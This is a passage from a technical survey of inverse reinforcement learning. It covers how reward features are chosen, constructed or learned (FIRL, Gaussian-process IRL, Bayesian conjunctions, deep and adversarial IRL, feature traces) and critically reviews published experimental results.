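One learner may put all the weight on distance (0.549 and 0), and another may put it all on time (0 and 0.275). Both make the same predictions for every trip in the record. But if the driver can choose between 6 km of city streets at 30 km/h and 12 km of motorway at 120 km/h, which takes half as long, the first learner predicts the motorway on 4% of trips and the second on 84%. The starting weights or the penalty determines how a learner splits the weight between the two features, and the driver's behaviour does not affect the split.

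Short lists also have a drawback, because they can leave out features that the true reward depends on. Abbeel and Ng show that if the features can't represent the true reward exactly, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest reward error in any state. A feature that matters slightly everywhere is therefore fairly safe to omit, unlike one that matters enormously in a few places, such as the edge of a cliff. Automatic selection can do some of this pruning, but someone still has to write the longer list it selects from.

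### Units and noisy features

The weights can normally compensate for a change of units, but such a change can do harm when a method measures distances between feature expectations, as apprenticeship learning does. Suppose the user records distance in kilometres and waiting in hours, and the method stops once its policy matches the expert's feature expectations to within 0.1. The policy may then drive 0.1 km further than the expert, which hardly matters, or wait six minutes longer, which this driver dislikes as much as driving 13.6 km.

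Neu and Szepesvári identified a hidden assumption in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012, first published in 2007). The guarantee assumes a limit on the length of the true weight vector, which depends on the features' units. Choosing units that make the vector short requires a rough idea of the weights, which the user hoped to learn. In a sailing problem that Neu and Szepesvári also used, the true weights on six features ranged from −1 to −100,000.

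They proposed a method that adjusts the weights until the predicted action probabilities match the expert's. Its main version uses natural gradients, which measure each adjustment by how much it changes the predicted behaviour rather than the weights. In principle, the method takes the same path through the possible policies whatever units the features are measured in.

The test used 10 by 10 grids with five essentially random features, and each method received ten demonstrations of 100 steps. Two further versions of the test changed the features. The first replaced them with random mixtures of all five, which goes further than changing units, but the true reward is still a weighted sum of the new features. The second added random noise of up to half of each feature's maximum, so in general no weighted sum gives the true reward. The error is the squared difference between the learned and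 the expert's action probabilities, weighted towards the states the expert visits often.

| Method | Original features | Mixed features | Noisy features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method | 0.047 | 0.070 | 0.247 |
| Plain gradients | 0.001 | 0.026 | 0.138 |
| Gradients with adaptive step sizes | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Natural gradients | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.016 |

Noise multiplied the error of Abbeel and Ng's method by five, even though Neu and Szepesvári counted only the best policy it found in 100 iterations. Natural gradients did much better, but their error still tripled. The evidence on mixing is weaker. Neu and Szepesvári conclude from a separate plot of 25 runs that mixing hurts the max-margin method badly. In the table, however, the method's average error rises only from 0.047 to 0.070, a small change next to the standard deviation of 0.148 on the original features.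 Mixing hurt plain gradients more clearly at first, although they eventually reached good solutions. A suitable algorithm can therefore make the features' units nearly irrelevant, but it can only reduce the damage from features that measure the wrong thing.

### A test for missing features

A robot that learns from people in their homes will encounter preferences its designers never thought of. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the robot a way to detect them. Most methods fix the rationality coefficient β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with the reward weights. The inferred β is high for a reward that explains the person's behaviour well. If β is low for every reward the robot can represent, the behaviour looks random under all of them, and a feature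 is probably missing.

Since larger weights can make up for a lower β, the test needs candidate weight vectors of equal length, which Bobu and colleagues set to 1. They calculate the posterior over a finite set of weight vectors and β values, and use 1,500 computer-generated trajectories to approximate the range of things the person might have done.

In an illustration by Bobu and colleagues, a robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot has features for the efficiency of the motion, the distance from the table, and the closeness to a laptop. A computer-generated demonstration of keeping the cup near the table gave the correct weights and the highest available β. A person's demonstration of the same task gave the correct weights with a somewhat lower β, because people are less precise. The researchers then generated a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup away from the person's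 body, for which the robot has no feature. The posterior spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

The robot can respond by asking for clarification or by ignoring the input. In another of their examples, a person pushes on the moving arm to keep the cup upright, and the robot has no feature for that. A learner with a fixed β changed its weight on distance from the table and began to oscillate. The learner that estimated β largely left the weight alone. Because the full calculation is too slow for this setting, the robot compares the push with the gentlest one that would have changed its features by the same amount:

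β̂ = n / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u\* is the gentlest push with the same effect, n is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person is assumed to mind the effort. Pushing the arm straight down brings it closer to the table efficiently, so β̂ is high. A mostly sideways push that also lowers the arm gives a low β̂.

A low β does not identify the missing feature, and it can also result from a clumsy demonstrator. The user also has to choose the threshold below which the robot raises a flag or, for corrections, collect examples in which the right answer is known. The more serious weakness, which Bobu and colleagues acknowledge, is that the wrong features can sometimes explain the behaviour well. In the ten days of commuting, for example, a learner with distance as its only feature finds that a preference for distance fits perfectly at β = 0.693, so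 the test detects no problem. Adding the gym trips lowers the best β to 0.21, compared with 1.36 when waiting is on the feature list, though the two values are only roughly comparable because the second depends on the units of waiting. The test therefore needs varied demonstrations, and more of them as the feature list grows, because a richer list can explain more behaviour by accident. Once the robot detects that a feature is missing, a person can teach it that feature directly, as Bobu and colleagues proposed in their 2022 paper.

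### What the work saves

Writing the whole reward by hand also requires a feature list, so IRL mainly saves the work of choosing the weights, which can be the harder part. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down a reward for driving well. From their work on robots and conversations with engineers in industry, they concluded that this difficulty was a significant barrier to using reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi note, however, that a roughly specified reward is good enough in many domains.

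Ziebart and colleagues compared a hand-written reward with a learned one for predicting taxi routes. By hand, they set a cost per mile that was higher on slower roads, and predicted that drivers would take the fastest route. On trips held back from training, these predictions shared 72.4% of their distance with the real routes, compared with 78.8% for the learned costs. At least 90% of the distance matched on 43.1% of trips with the hand-written cost and 53.0% with the learned costs. This is a worthwhile gain, but the hand-written cost reflects only one idea about what drivers want. A designer who spent a few days adjusting all 22 costs might have closed some of the gap, though the study didn't test this.

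The helicopter flip supports the opposite conclusion. An hour of hand-tuning, guided by a pilot's recordings, produced weights that the team could fly, while the algorithm's own weights were often unsafe. The team had a good simulator and knew a great deal about control. Most of the helicopter's features measure deviations from a target path, which a person had to specify. In later work, *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (Abbeel, Coates and Ng, 2010), the team made better use of the demonstrations by inferring the path from about five good ones of each manoeuvre. A fairly wide range of weights then worked well, which had often not been true with hand-specified paths. They think this is because the inferred path was close to one the helicopter could fly. They could teach the helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour while still choosing the reward by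 hand.

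## Selecting or building features from a larger list

A user who isn't sure which features matter can list many simple candidates and use the demonstrations to select among them. Sometimes the candidates also need to be combined. Suppose a driver's reward per kilometre is −2 on city streets at any hour, −1 on the motorway outside rush hour, and −4 on the motorway during rush hour. With the yes/no features "motorway" and "rush hour", a weighted sum gives the same difference in reward between the motorway and city streets at every hour, so no weights fit this driver. Adding a third feature, "motorway and rush hour", would solve the problem, but with dozens of candidates there are too many combinations to write out by hand.

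### Growing a tree of features

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, automated this step with an algorithm called FIRL. The user supplies a large list of component features, which are simple yes/no properties of a state. FIRL starts with no reward features at all and alternates between two steps:

1. Optimise: find a reward for each state that makes the demonstrations optimal and stays as close as possible to what the current reward features can express.
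2. Fit: grow a regression tree that predicts these rewards from the component features. Each leaf of the tree becomes a reward feature.

A regression tree splits the states with a series of yes/no questions. A standard rule is to choose the question that most reduces the squared error when each group is assigned its average reward. The driver's four situations have rewards of −2, −2, −1 and −4, with a squared error of 4.75 around their mean. Asking about rush hour reduces the error to 2.5, while the motorway question only reduces it to 4.5, so rush hour comes first. Within rush hour, asking about the motorway reduces the error by another 2. The path to a leaf is a logical conjunction, such as "rush hour and motorway".

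Outside rush hour, the motorway question would remove only 0.5. If the stopping rule requires more, the tree treats both roads alike there, and the driver's mild preference for the motorway is lost. The next optimisation step can restore the difference if the demonstrations require it, but the user still has to decide how finely the tree may split and when to stop alternating.

Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with two experts. The "lawful" expert drove fast but not in the right lane, and the "outlaw" drove fast except near police cars. When imitating the lawful expert, FIRL averaged a speed of 2.31, close to the expert's 2.41. Abbeel and Ng's method and another linear method, maximum margin planning, both averaged about 1.06. The misprediction rates were much closer, at 22.9% for FIRL and 27.0% for maximum margin planning, so this measure showed little of the difference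 in behaviour.

Average speed can also be a misleading measure. Levine and colleagues also tried a boosting method, which adds features by training classifiers on the existing ones but cannot discard irrelevant candidates. When they started it from a relevant speed feature, the resulting policy matched the lawful expert's average speed exactly but still sometimes sped in the right lane.

### Relevance weights in a Gaussian process

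FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal, so it has to find a reward that explains even the expert's mistakes. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) replaced the tree with a smooth function and added a model of a noisy expert.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here the function takes a state's feature values and returns its reward. The user chooses a kernel, which gives the covariance between the rewards of any two states. Writing x_ik for the value of feature k in state i, the basic kernel is

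k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = v exp(−½ Σ_k λ_k (x_ik − x_jk)²)

The number v sets how widely rewards vary overall. Levine and colleagues call it β, but it is not the rationality coefficient. Each λ_k is the relevance weight of one feature. Suppose two routes differ only in length, by 2 km. If λ_km is 0, their rewards have a correlation of 1 and must be equal, so distance doesn't affect the reward. At 0.1 the correlation is 0.82, and at 2 it is 0.02, so the two rewards are nearly independent. The algorithm learns the relevance weights from the demonstrations, together with v and the rewards u at a set of reference states called inducing points. It then interpolates the rewards of all other states.

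To score a candidate solution, the algorithm adds two quantities:

log P(demonstrations | R) + log P(u, v, λ)

The first is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the maximum entropy model. This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, except that Q assumes the expert will keep acting noisily in later steps. The second is

−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| + log P(v, λ) + constant

where K holds the kernel values between the inducing points. Its first term penalises rewards that differ between states the kernel treats as similar. The next favours simple kernels, which tie many rewards together, and log P(v, λ) is a prior on the kernel's settings.

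Without that prior, the score goes to infinity as all the relevance weights and rewards shrink to zero, so the best-scoring answer is the all-zero reward that troubled Ng and Russell. Levine and colleagues prevent this with a penalty on inducing points whose rewards determine each other. They also add a penalty that pushes relevance weights towards zero, and they chose its formula because it gave the best results.

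They compared the methods in objectworld, a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects at random positions. The reward is positive within 3 cells of colour 1 and 2 cells of colour 2, negative if only the first condition holds, and zero elsewhere. The features were distances to the nearest object of each colour, or 128 yes/no versions of them in the smallest case. From 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the Gaussian process learned rewards that led to policies as good as those from the true reward. Its performance also held up as they added irrelevant colours. FIRL did consistently worse, probably because the demonstrations were suboptimal. In one example, it found an overly complex reward that made the expert's mistakes optimal.

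A highway experiment gives better evidence that the method found the right features. The expert drove as fast as possible, but near police vehicles it drove at no more than twice the speed of traffic. With yes/no features, the Gaussian process did only modestly better than the other methods on the highway used for the demonstrations. It did much better than they did on new highways, which suggests that the other methods had fitted the behaviour using the wrong features. Levine and colleagues say they deliberately chose tasks that are hard for linear rewards. They expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when the user already has features whose weighted sum gives the reward.

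### A prior over combinations

A Gaussian process gives relevance weights but no readable formula for the reward. *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Choi and Kim, 2013) returned to logical conjunctions and used them in Bayesian IRL. The user supplies yes/no atomic features, and each reward feature is a conjunction in which any atomic feature can be included as is, negated, or left out. With 18 atomic features, there are up to 3¹⁸ conjunctions, or about 387 million.

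Choi and Kim use a prior called the Indian buffet process so that they don't have to fix the number of reward features in advance. It goes through the atomic features one by one. The m-th feature joins each existing conjunction with probability k/m, where k is the number of features already in that conjunction, and starts α/m new conjunctions on average. For 18 atomic features, the expected number of conjunctions is about 3.5 when α = 1 and 10.5 when α = 3. Another part of the prior can switch off an atomic feature in every conjunction.

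The random walk of Bayesian IRL then moves through sets of conjunctions as well as weights. At each step, the algorithm may add or remove an atomic feature, flip a negation, propose new conjunctions or change a weight.

In objectworld, this method found four reward features where FIRL needed 21. FIRL's tree places every state in exactly one leaf, whereas this method's conjunctions can overlap and add up. The two features with the largest weights had the right form. One had a weight of 8.61 for being near colours 1 and 2, and the other had a weight of −11.53 for being near colour 1 but not colour 2. The other two features both involved a third colour, which has no effect on the true reward, so the method still selected some irrelevant candidates. The candidate list also included the exact distances used in the true reward, which a user with a real problem can't count on.

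When the expert sometimes acted at random, Choi and Kim's method did better than both FIRL and the Gaussian process. It did slightly worse than the Gaussian process on the highway task. Choi and Kim then applied it to 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, where the true reward is unknown, and measured how well it predicted held-out trips.

| Method | Correct turns | Correct share of route distance |
|---|---|---|
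| Shortest path | 77.1% | 32.9% |
| Weights set by counting how often drivers used each feature | 83.8% | 43.4% |
| Maximum entropy IRL, all atomic features | 80.3% | 42.8% |
| Bayesian IRL (most probable reward), all atomic features | 85.0% | 46.9% |
| Constructed features | 86.3% | 48.7% |

Constructing features improved on Bayesian IRL with the plain list by 1.8 percentage points of route distance. This improvement is small and, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9, not very certain. Simple counting did slightly better than maximum entropy IRL.

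The constructed features are easy to read, which makes them easier to criticise. Hard left turns have the largest penalty, −2.40. Motorways also have a penalty, and Choi and Kim attribute the drivers' preference for smaller streets to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. It is therefore worth checking the motorway penalty before using these weights to plan a long trip.

### Polynomials of the state

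Conjunctions can only combine yes/no features, but a robot's state usually consists of continuous quantities such as angles and velocities. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) use every state variable, every square and every product of two different variables as candidate features. A state with d variables has d + d(d + 1)/2 candidates, so a state with four variables has 14.

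The squares and products record how behaviour varies. A car that keeps to the middle of its lane and one that weaves equally to both sides have the same average position, but the weaving car has a larger average squared position. In general, the covariance of the state is

cov(s) = E[ssᵀ] − E[s]E[s]ᵀ

When the candidate features are the state variables, their squares and their pairwise products, their averages give E[s] and E[ssᵀ]. A policy that matches the expert's averages for all of these features therefore matches the mean and covariance of the states the expert visits, but its distribution of states may still differ from the expert's in other ways.

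To shorten the list, Baimukashev and colleagues use the maximum entropy model, in which a trajectory's log-probability equals its total reward plus a constant. A feature that contributes to the reward should therefore correlate with log-probability. They estimate how common each state is in the demonstrations, and multiply these densities along each trajectory to get its probability. Then they rank each candidate by its F-statistic, which for N trajectories and a correlation of ρ is

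F = ρ²(N − 2) / (1 − ρ²)

Ranking by F gives the same order as ranking by the size of the correlation. The algorithm keeps the top candidates and learns their weights with maximum entropy IRL.

This shortcut avoids a new round of planning for every possible feature set, but it evaluates each candidate separately, so it can keep two that measure nearly the same thing. It also relies on differences between the demonstrations. If every demonstration keeps a pole perfectly upright, the pole's angle doesn't vary and can't correlate with anything, even though it may be all the expert cares about.

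The tests used three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging a two-link arm above a given height. The scores are average total rewards under the true reward function, so higher is better.

| Features | Pendulum | Pole on a cart | Two-link arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
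| Selected candidates | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

Selection clearly improved reward only on the cart task. On the other two tasks, using the whole list worked about as well, though the selected features brought the distribution of visited states closer to the expert's. On the arm task, the learned policy took almost twice as many steps as the benchmark. The hand-picked features failed on two tasks after several attempts, but the people who chose them also developed the competing method.

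### More candidates than demonstrations

A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), adds third-order terms and applies the method to simulated walking robots. A state with 17 variables then has 1,139 candidate features, while there are only 150 demonstrations. Even if no candidate were related to trajectory probability, about 57 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

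The team changed the selection to estimate the probability of each state given the previous one, instead of treating the states along a trajectory as independent. They also added trajectories from a poorly trained agent and gave them low probability labels. These trajectories are meant to reduce overfitting, and they should also help with the upright pole, since a poor agent lets it fall. However, a user without a reward to train such an agent on would need another source of bad examples.

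The final rewards have only 10 to 20 terms. On the Walker2d robot, the selected features scored 3,108, compared with 1,233 for hand-made features, 1,856 for a method with a neural-network reward, and 4,242 for the expert. On the HalfCheetah robot, the state variables alone scored 4,923, and selection raised this to 5,514. One of those variables is forward velocity, which is nearly the same quantity that the true reward is based on.

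A short formula also lets the user edit the reward. Baimukashev and colleagues doubled the weight on forward velocity in the HalfCheetah reward, and the agent's measured velocity rose from 0.12 to 0.17. Halving the weight lowered it to 0.09. Both changes were in the expected direction but smaller than the standard deviations, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.18. All the demonstrations came from trained agents in simulation, so the method's performance with human demonstrators is unknown.

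### Features from the policy itself

Metelli, Pirotta and Restelli, in *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), do without a candidate list. They first fit a policy with adjustable parameters θ to the demonstrations. If the fitted policy is the best of its form, a small change in θ has no first-order effect on the average reward, so

Σ_{s,a} d(s, a) ∇_θ log π(a | s) Q(s, a) = 0

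where d(s, a) is the discounted frequency with which the expert takes action a in state s. Each parameter contributes one linear equation in the unknown values Q. The solutions form a linear space, and standard matrix methods find a set of basis functions for it, which serve as features. The method converts these into reward features and selects the combination under which departures from the expert's policy cost most. It needs no repeated planning.

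The result depends heavily on the form of the policy. Suppose one free parameter sets the commuter's probability of taking route A. At the observed 80%, the equation becomes 0.16(Q(A) − Q(B)) = 0, so the two routes must be equally good. This is because the method has no noise model, and a commuter who preferred A and could choose any probability would always take A.

In a problem with 100 states and four actions, a policy with ten parameters leaves at least 390 independent features, far too many to identify the reward. The most flexible policy leaves 100, but these only raise or lower the values of all the actions in a state together, so they imply no preference between actions. Metelli and colleagues warn that a complex policy can lead to overfitting and that a simple one imposes fewer constraints, so the user has to choose how complex to make the policy instead of choosing the features.

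The conversion to rewards is a form of shaping that uses the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. In a master's thesis with the same title, Metelli (2017) reports that agents learned faster with the recovered reward than with the true one. But an action with no alternatives always has an advantage of zero. In the earlier bridge example, crossing the bridge would therefore get a reward of zero, and this is the normalisation that led to wrong predictions after the road extension.

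In more recent theory from the same line of work, *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) rates a reward as more compatible with the demonstrations the closer the expert comes to the best achievable performance under it. A user could grade rewards built from different candidate lists this way. The user could reject some rewards but couldn't choose between all those that remain, because even the all-zero reward would get a perfect grade.

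### What the user still supplies

| Method | Starting material | Other choices |
|---|---|---|
| FIRL | Yes/no component features | When to stop splitting and alternating |
| Gaussian process IRL | Yes/no or continuous features | Kernel, penalties, inducing points, number of restarts |
| Bayesian conjunctions | Yes/no atomic features | β, prior on the weights, α and the settings that limit how many atomic features to use |
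| Polynomial selection | State variables, polynomial degree | Width of the density estimate, number of terms to keep |
| Policy-derived features | Form of the policy | For continuous problems, how close two states or actions must be to count as similar |

Random restarts matter because the Gaussian process score can have several peaks, and the search may stop at a poor one. Levine and colleagues needed them to consistently find a good solution with their more flexible kernel.

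### When to select from a list

Selection suits a user who can measure everything likely to matter but doesn't know which measurements count or how they combine. Someone who already has a short, trusted list can start with a linear reward. For camera images, single pixels make poor candidates, and Baimukashev and colleagues suggest learning a smaller set of variables first. Neural networks can represent a wider range of rewards. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes FIRL and Choi and Kim's method as limited to certain nonlinear rewards.

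If people need to inspect or edit the reward, conjunctions work well for yes/no properties and polynomials for continuous ones. A Gaussian process is better for a smooth relationship of unknown shape. FIRL is a risky choice for human demonstrations because it treats mistakes as optimal.

Whichever method the user picks, they should include an environment that didn't supply the demonstrations when testing it, since the highway experiments show how little a test in the original environment can reveal. They should also try replacing a selected feature with a rejected one. In the earlier example where all traffic moved at 30 km/h, a method that prefers short lists might keep distance and drop driving time, although the data support both equally. If the replacement doesn't change the fit, the user needs demonstrations in which the two features differ.

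No selection method can recover something that the starting material doesn't measure. If waiting time is missing from the commuter's list, a polynomial method could add distance squared, but that wouldn't replace waiting time.

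## Learning the reward with neural networks, human teaching or language models

A user who can't write a list of candidate features has three alternatives. A neural network can compute the reward directly from the raw state, such as a map or the positions of a robot's joints, but this requires extra assumptions about what rewards look like. A person can teach a robot the features one at a time by moving its arm, which takes time and a clear idea of what matters. A language model can write the reward as a program based on the demonstrations, but the state must be in a form the model can read, and the program will also reflect what the model learned about the world in training.

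### Passing the error through a network

In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The network takes a description of state s and returns a reward r(s), which depends on the network's weights θ. As in ordinary maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. Let μ_D(s) be the average number of visits to s in a demonstration. The average log-likelihood of a demonstration is then

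L = Σ_s μ_D(s) r(s) − log Z, where Z = Σ_τ exp(Σ_{s∈τ} r(s))

A small increase in r(s) raises the first term at the rate μ_D(s). It raises log Z at the rate E[μ(s)], the number of visits to s that the current reward predicts, because each trajectory contributes its visits to s in proportion to its probability. So

∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]

and the chain rule gives the gradient for the network's weights:

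∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) ∂r(s)/∂θ

The learner computes the difference in visits by solving the MDP, and computes ∂r/∂θ by backpropagation, the standard training algorithm for neural networks. In the commuter example, suppose the network starts by giving both routes the same reward. The learner then predicts each route on 50% of days, while the commuter takes A on 80%, so the difference in visits is +0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. The update changes the weights to raise A's reward and lower B's. With a linear reward, ∂r/∂w is the feature vector, and the gradient becomes the difference between feature expectations, which is −0.6 for w_km and +0.6 for w_wait.

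A network can represent far more rewards than a weighted sum, so more of them fit the data. For example, the reward the commuter's network assigns to a 15 km detour depends on its design and starting weights. The training objective also penalises large weights (weight decay). This penalty acts as a prior, but it is hard to say which rewards it favours.

Wulfmeier and colleagues tested the network on demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. In objectworld, it matched the Gaussian process method but needed more demonstrations, and it overfitted slightly more when they added irrelevant colours. They also designed a harder task called binaryworld, in which every cell is red or blue. The reward is positive if exactly four cells in the surrounding 3 by 3 square are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Any single cell's colour is a poor predictor of the reward,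 and logical conjunctions are a poor way to represent the rule because 252 of the 512 possible colour patterns have a nonzero reward. The network learned the rule well, while the Gaussian process needed more demonstrations and produced a reward that was too smooth.

In these tests the network still received useful features, such as distances to objects or the colours of the neighbouring cells. In a further test it received only a map of which object was in which cell, and had to learn the spatial features with convolutional filters, which combine each cell with its neighbours. It approached the performance of the version with ready-made features but needed more demonstrations. The filter sizes determine how far away an object can be and still affect the reward. The method also has to solve the whole MDP at every update, so it needs a known transition model and a state space small enough to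 plan in.

### Learning a cost on a real robot

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed the need for a transition model. They work with a cost c, the negative of the reward, and estimate Z from M sampled trajectories instead of calculating it. If the robot's current controller produces trajectory τ with probability density q(τ), the quantity to minimise is

(average cost of the demonstrations) + log[(1/M) Σⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)]

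Dividing by q corrects for the controller producing some motions more often than others. The estimate is poor if the controller rarely produces low-cost motions, so the robot repeatedly runs its controller, uses the new samples to update the cost, and adjusts the controller to lower that cost. When an update used few samples, Finn and colleagues had to add the demonstrations to them. Otherwise the learner could keep improving its score by giving every sampled motion a higher cost than the demonstrations.

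The cost networks had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters, and the simulated tasks supplied 20 to 40 demonstrations. Penalising large weights was not enough, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties on how the cost c_t changes from one time step t to the next:

- Constant rate: Σ_t [(c_{t+1} − c_t) − (c_t − c_{t−1})]²
- Steady progress: Σ_t [max(0, c_t − c_{t−1} − 1)]²

The constant-rate penalty is zero for costs of 10, 8, 6 and 4 along a motion, and 18 for costs of 10, 9, 5 and 4. The other penalty applies to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall at every step, although the published formula only penalises a rise of more than 1. Both penalties encode beliefs about the task. Steady progress makes sense for putting a plate in a rack, but not for a patrol that ends where it began, because a cost that depends only on the state can't fall all the way round a loop.

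In simulated reaching and peg insertion, the constant-rate penalty improved results in all four test settings, and without it the robot failed to insert the peg. The progress penalty improved results in three of the four. Initialising the network as the identity function, which passes its input through unchanged, also improved generalisation. Finn and colleagues did this because they generally preferred simple costs.

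The real robot had to place a plate in a dish rack and pour almonds into a cup, and humans gave 20 to 30 demonstrations of each task. With an earlier sampling method, the robot never placed the plate correctly and got 10% of the almonds into the cup.

| Guided cost learning | Plate placed correctly | Almonds in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Controller learned together with the cost | 100% | 84.7% |
| New controller trained on the finished cost | 100% | 34% |
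| Simpler cost without a neural network | not tested | 0% |

The second row matters most for IRL because it shows whether the learned cost can be reused. On the pouring task, the learned cost often failed at new cup positions, although training the controller and the cost together at the new position worked well. In such cases, Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost, which solves the robot's task but leaves the user without a reusable reward.

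Finn and colleagues say that they used no manually designed cost features, but they did choose the network's inputs. For the plate task, these were the position and velocity of the gripper relative to the target, without the joint angles. This choice builds in the location of the goal and the assumption that the arm's posture doesn't matter. For the cup task, a separate network first compressed the camera images into a few feature points, because learning a cost directly from the pixels was too underdetermined to work. Their hand-written cost for the plate task, however, produced movements so aggressive that the robot cracked a plate.

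### Separating the reward from the shaping

A network has no trouble finding one of the shaped rewards described earlier, which explain the behaviour but fail when the environment changes. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to prevent this. Their method, AIRL, trains a policy π together with a second model, the discriminator, which judges whether a step came from the expert or from the policy:

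D(s, a, s′) = exp(f(s, a, s′)) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s))

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s). Here f is the learned reward, and −log π(a | s) is a bonus for unpredictable actions. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sources. D is then ½ everywhere, so f = log π, which only restates the behaviour.

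Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The term g is meant to be the reward and h to absorb the shaping. If the true reward r depends only on the state and the transitions are deterministic, the expert's log π is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value function of the maximum entropy model. Setting g = r and h = V matches this expression exactly. Fu and colleagues prove that g then equals the true reward up to a constant, provided the transitions connect the states well enough. One sufficient condition is that the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

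The restriction to g(s) excludes the unwanted rewards only if the true reward doesn't depend on the action. The bridge example breaks this assumption, because the driver's two roads start from the same state but have different rewards. A state-only reward can explain the driver's choices only by giving the bridge a reward of −0.778, since 0.9 × (−0.778) = −0.7. Once the city extends the side road to work, both roads lead from home to work, so the model predicts that the driver takes the side road on 50% of days, when the correct figure is 88%. Making each road a separate state would let g assign them different rewards, but the single choice at home would again give only one equation for three unknown rewards.

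*Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) instead lets the reward depend on the action and bases the shaping term on empowerment, a measure of the agent's influence over what happens next. The user of an adversarial method therefore chooses what the reward may depend on and what counts as shaping, as well as the many training parameters.

In their own experiments, Fu and colleagues found that AIRL roughly matched generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) when the environment stayed the same and did much better when it changed. GAIL, which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon published in 2016, also trains a policy against a discriminator but doesn't try to recover a reward. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so the experiments didn't test AIRL on human mistakes.

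### Adversarial methods in 2026

In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) compared a method in which a language model writes the reward with two baselines, GAIL and AIRL. They trained simulated robots to move and scored them with the true reward. For comparison, they also trained agents directly on the true reward with PPO, a standard RL algorithm.

| Method | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
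|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the true reward | 2,212 | 2,675 | 6,239 | 6,455 |
| GAIL, 10 demonstrations | 1,902 | 790 | 3,871 | 4,772 |
| GAIL, 200 demonstrations | 2,056 | 1,982 | 5,521 | 6,521 |
| AIRL, 200 demonstrations | 2,028 | 2,108 | 4,308 | 6,512 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 2,143 | 2,072 | 5,707 | 5,809 |
| GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2,106 | 2,229 | 6,085 | 5,921 |

With 200 demonstrations, AIRL reaches 92% of the PPO score on Hopper and matches it on Humanoid, but gets only 69% on Ant. The number of demonstrations matters a great deal. GAIL's score on Walker, for example, falls by more than half when it has ten instead of 200. Developers of a competing method ran these baselines, and AIRL specialists might have tuned AIRL better. The tests also kept each robot's dynamics the same, so they don't show whether AIRL's reward still works after the environment changes, which is its main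 claimed advantage.

### Teaching one feature at a time

A demonstration has to show both which features matter and how much each one matters. Bobu and colleagues (2022) separate the two. To teach a robot to keep a cup away from a laptop, a person places the robot's arm above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and then moves it away until the distance feels safe. This movement is called a feature trace. The person doesn't have to assign a number to any position, but the feature must weaken along the way.

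A small neural network φ learns the feature from pairs of states in the traces. For an earlier state s and a later state s′, training raises the probability

P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

A trace of 31 states, about the average length in the study, provides 465 such pairs. A second loss term encourages all traces to start at the same high value and end at the same low one. The teacher can override this by giving percentages, for example when a trace starts with the feature at half its maximum strength. After learning the features, the robot uses ordinary demonstrations or corrections to find their weights.

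Traces also include states that good demonstrations avoid. Someone who demonstrates the task well never holds the cup over the laptop, so the robot learns little about how bad that would be.

The researchers taught six features on a real robot arm. Distance from the table and distance from the laptop needed four traces each, but a feature for passing between two objects needed more. Twelve other people, all with a technical background, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse, since the pandemic prevented an in-person study. With ten traces per feature, their features were much closer to the correct ones than an untrained network's, and the difference from features taught by the researchers was not statistically significant.

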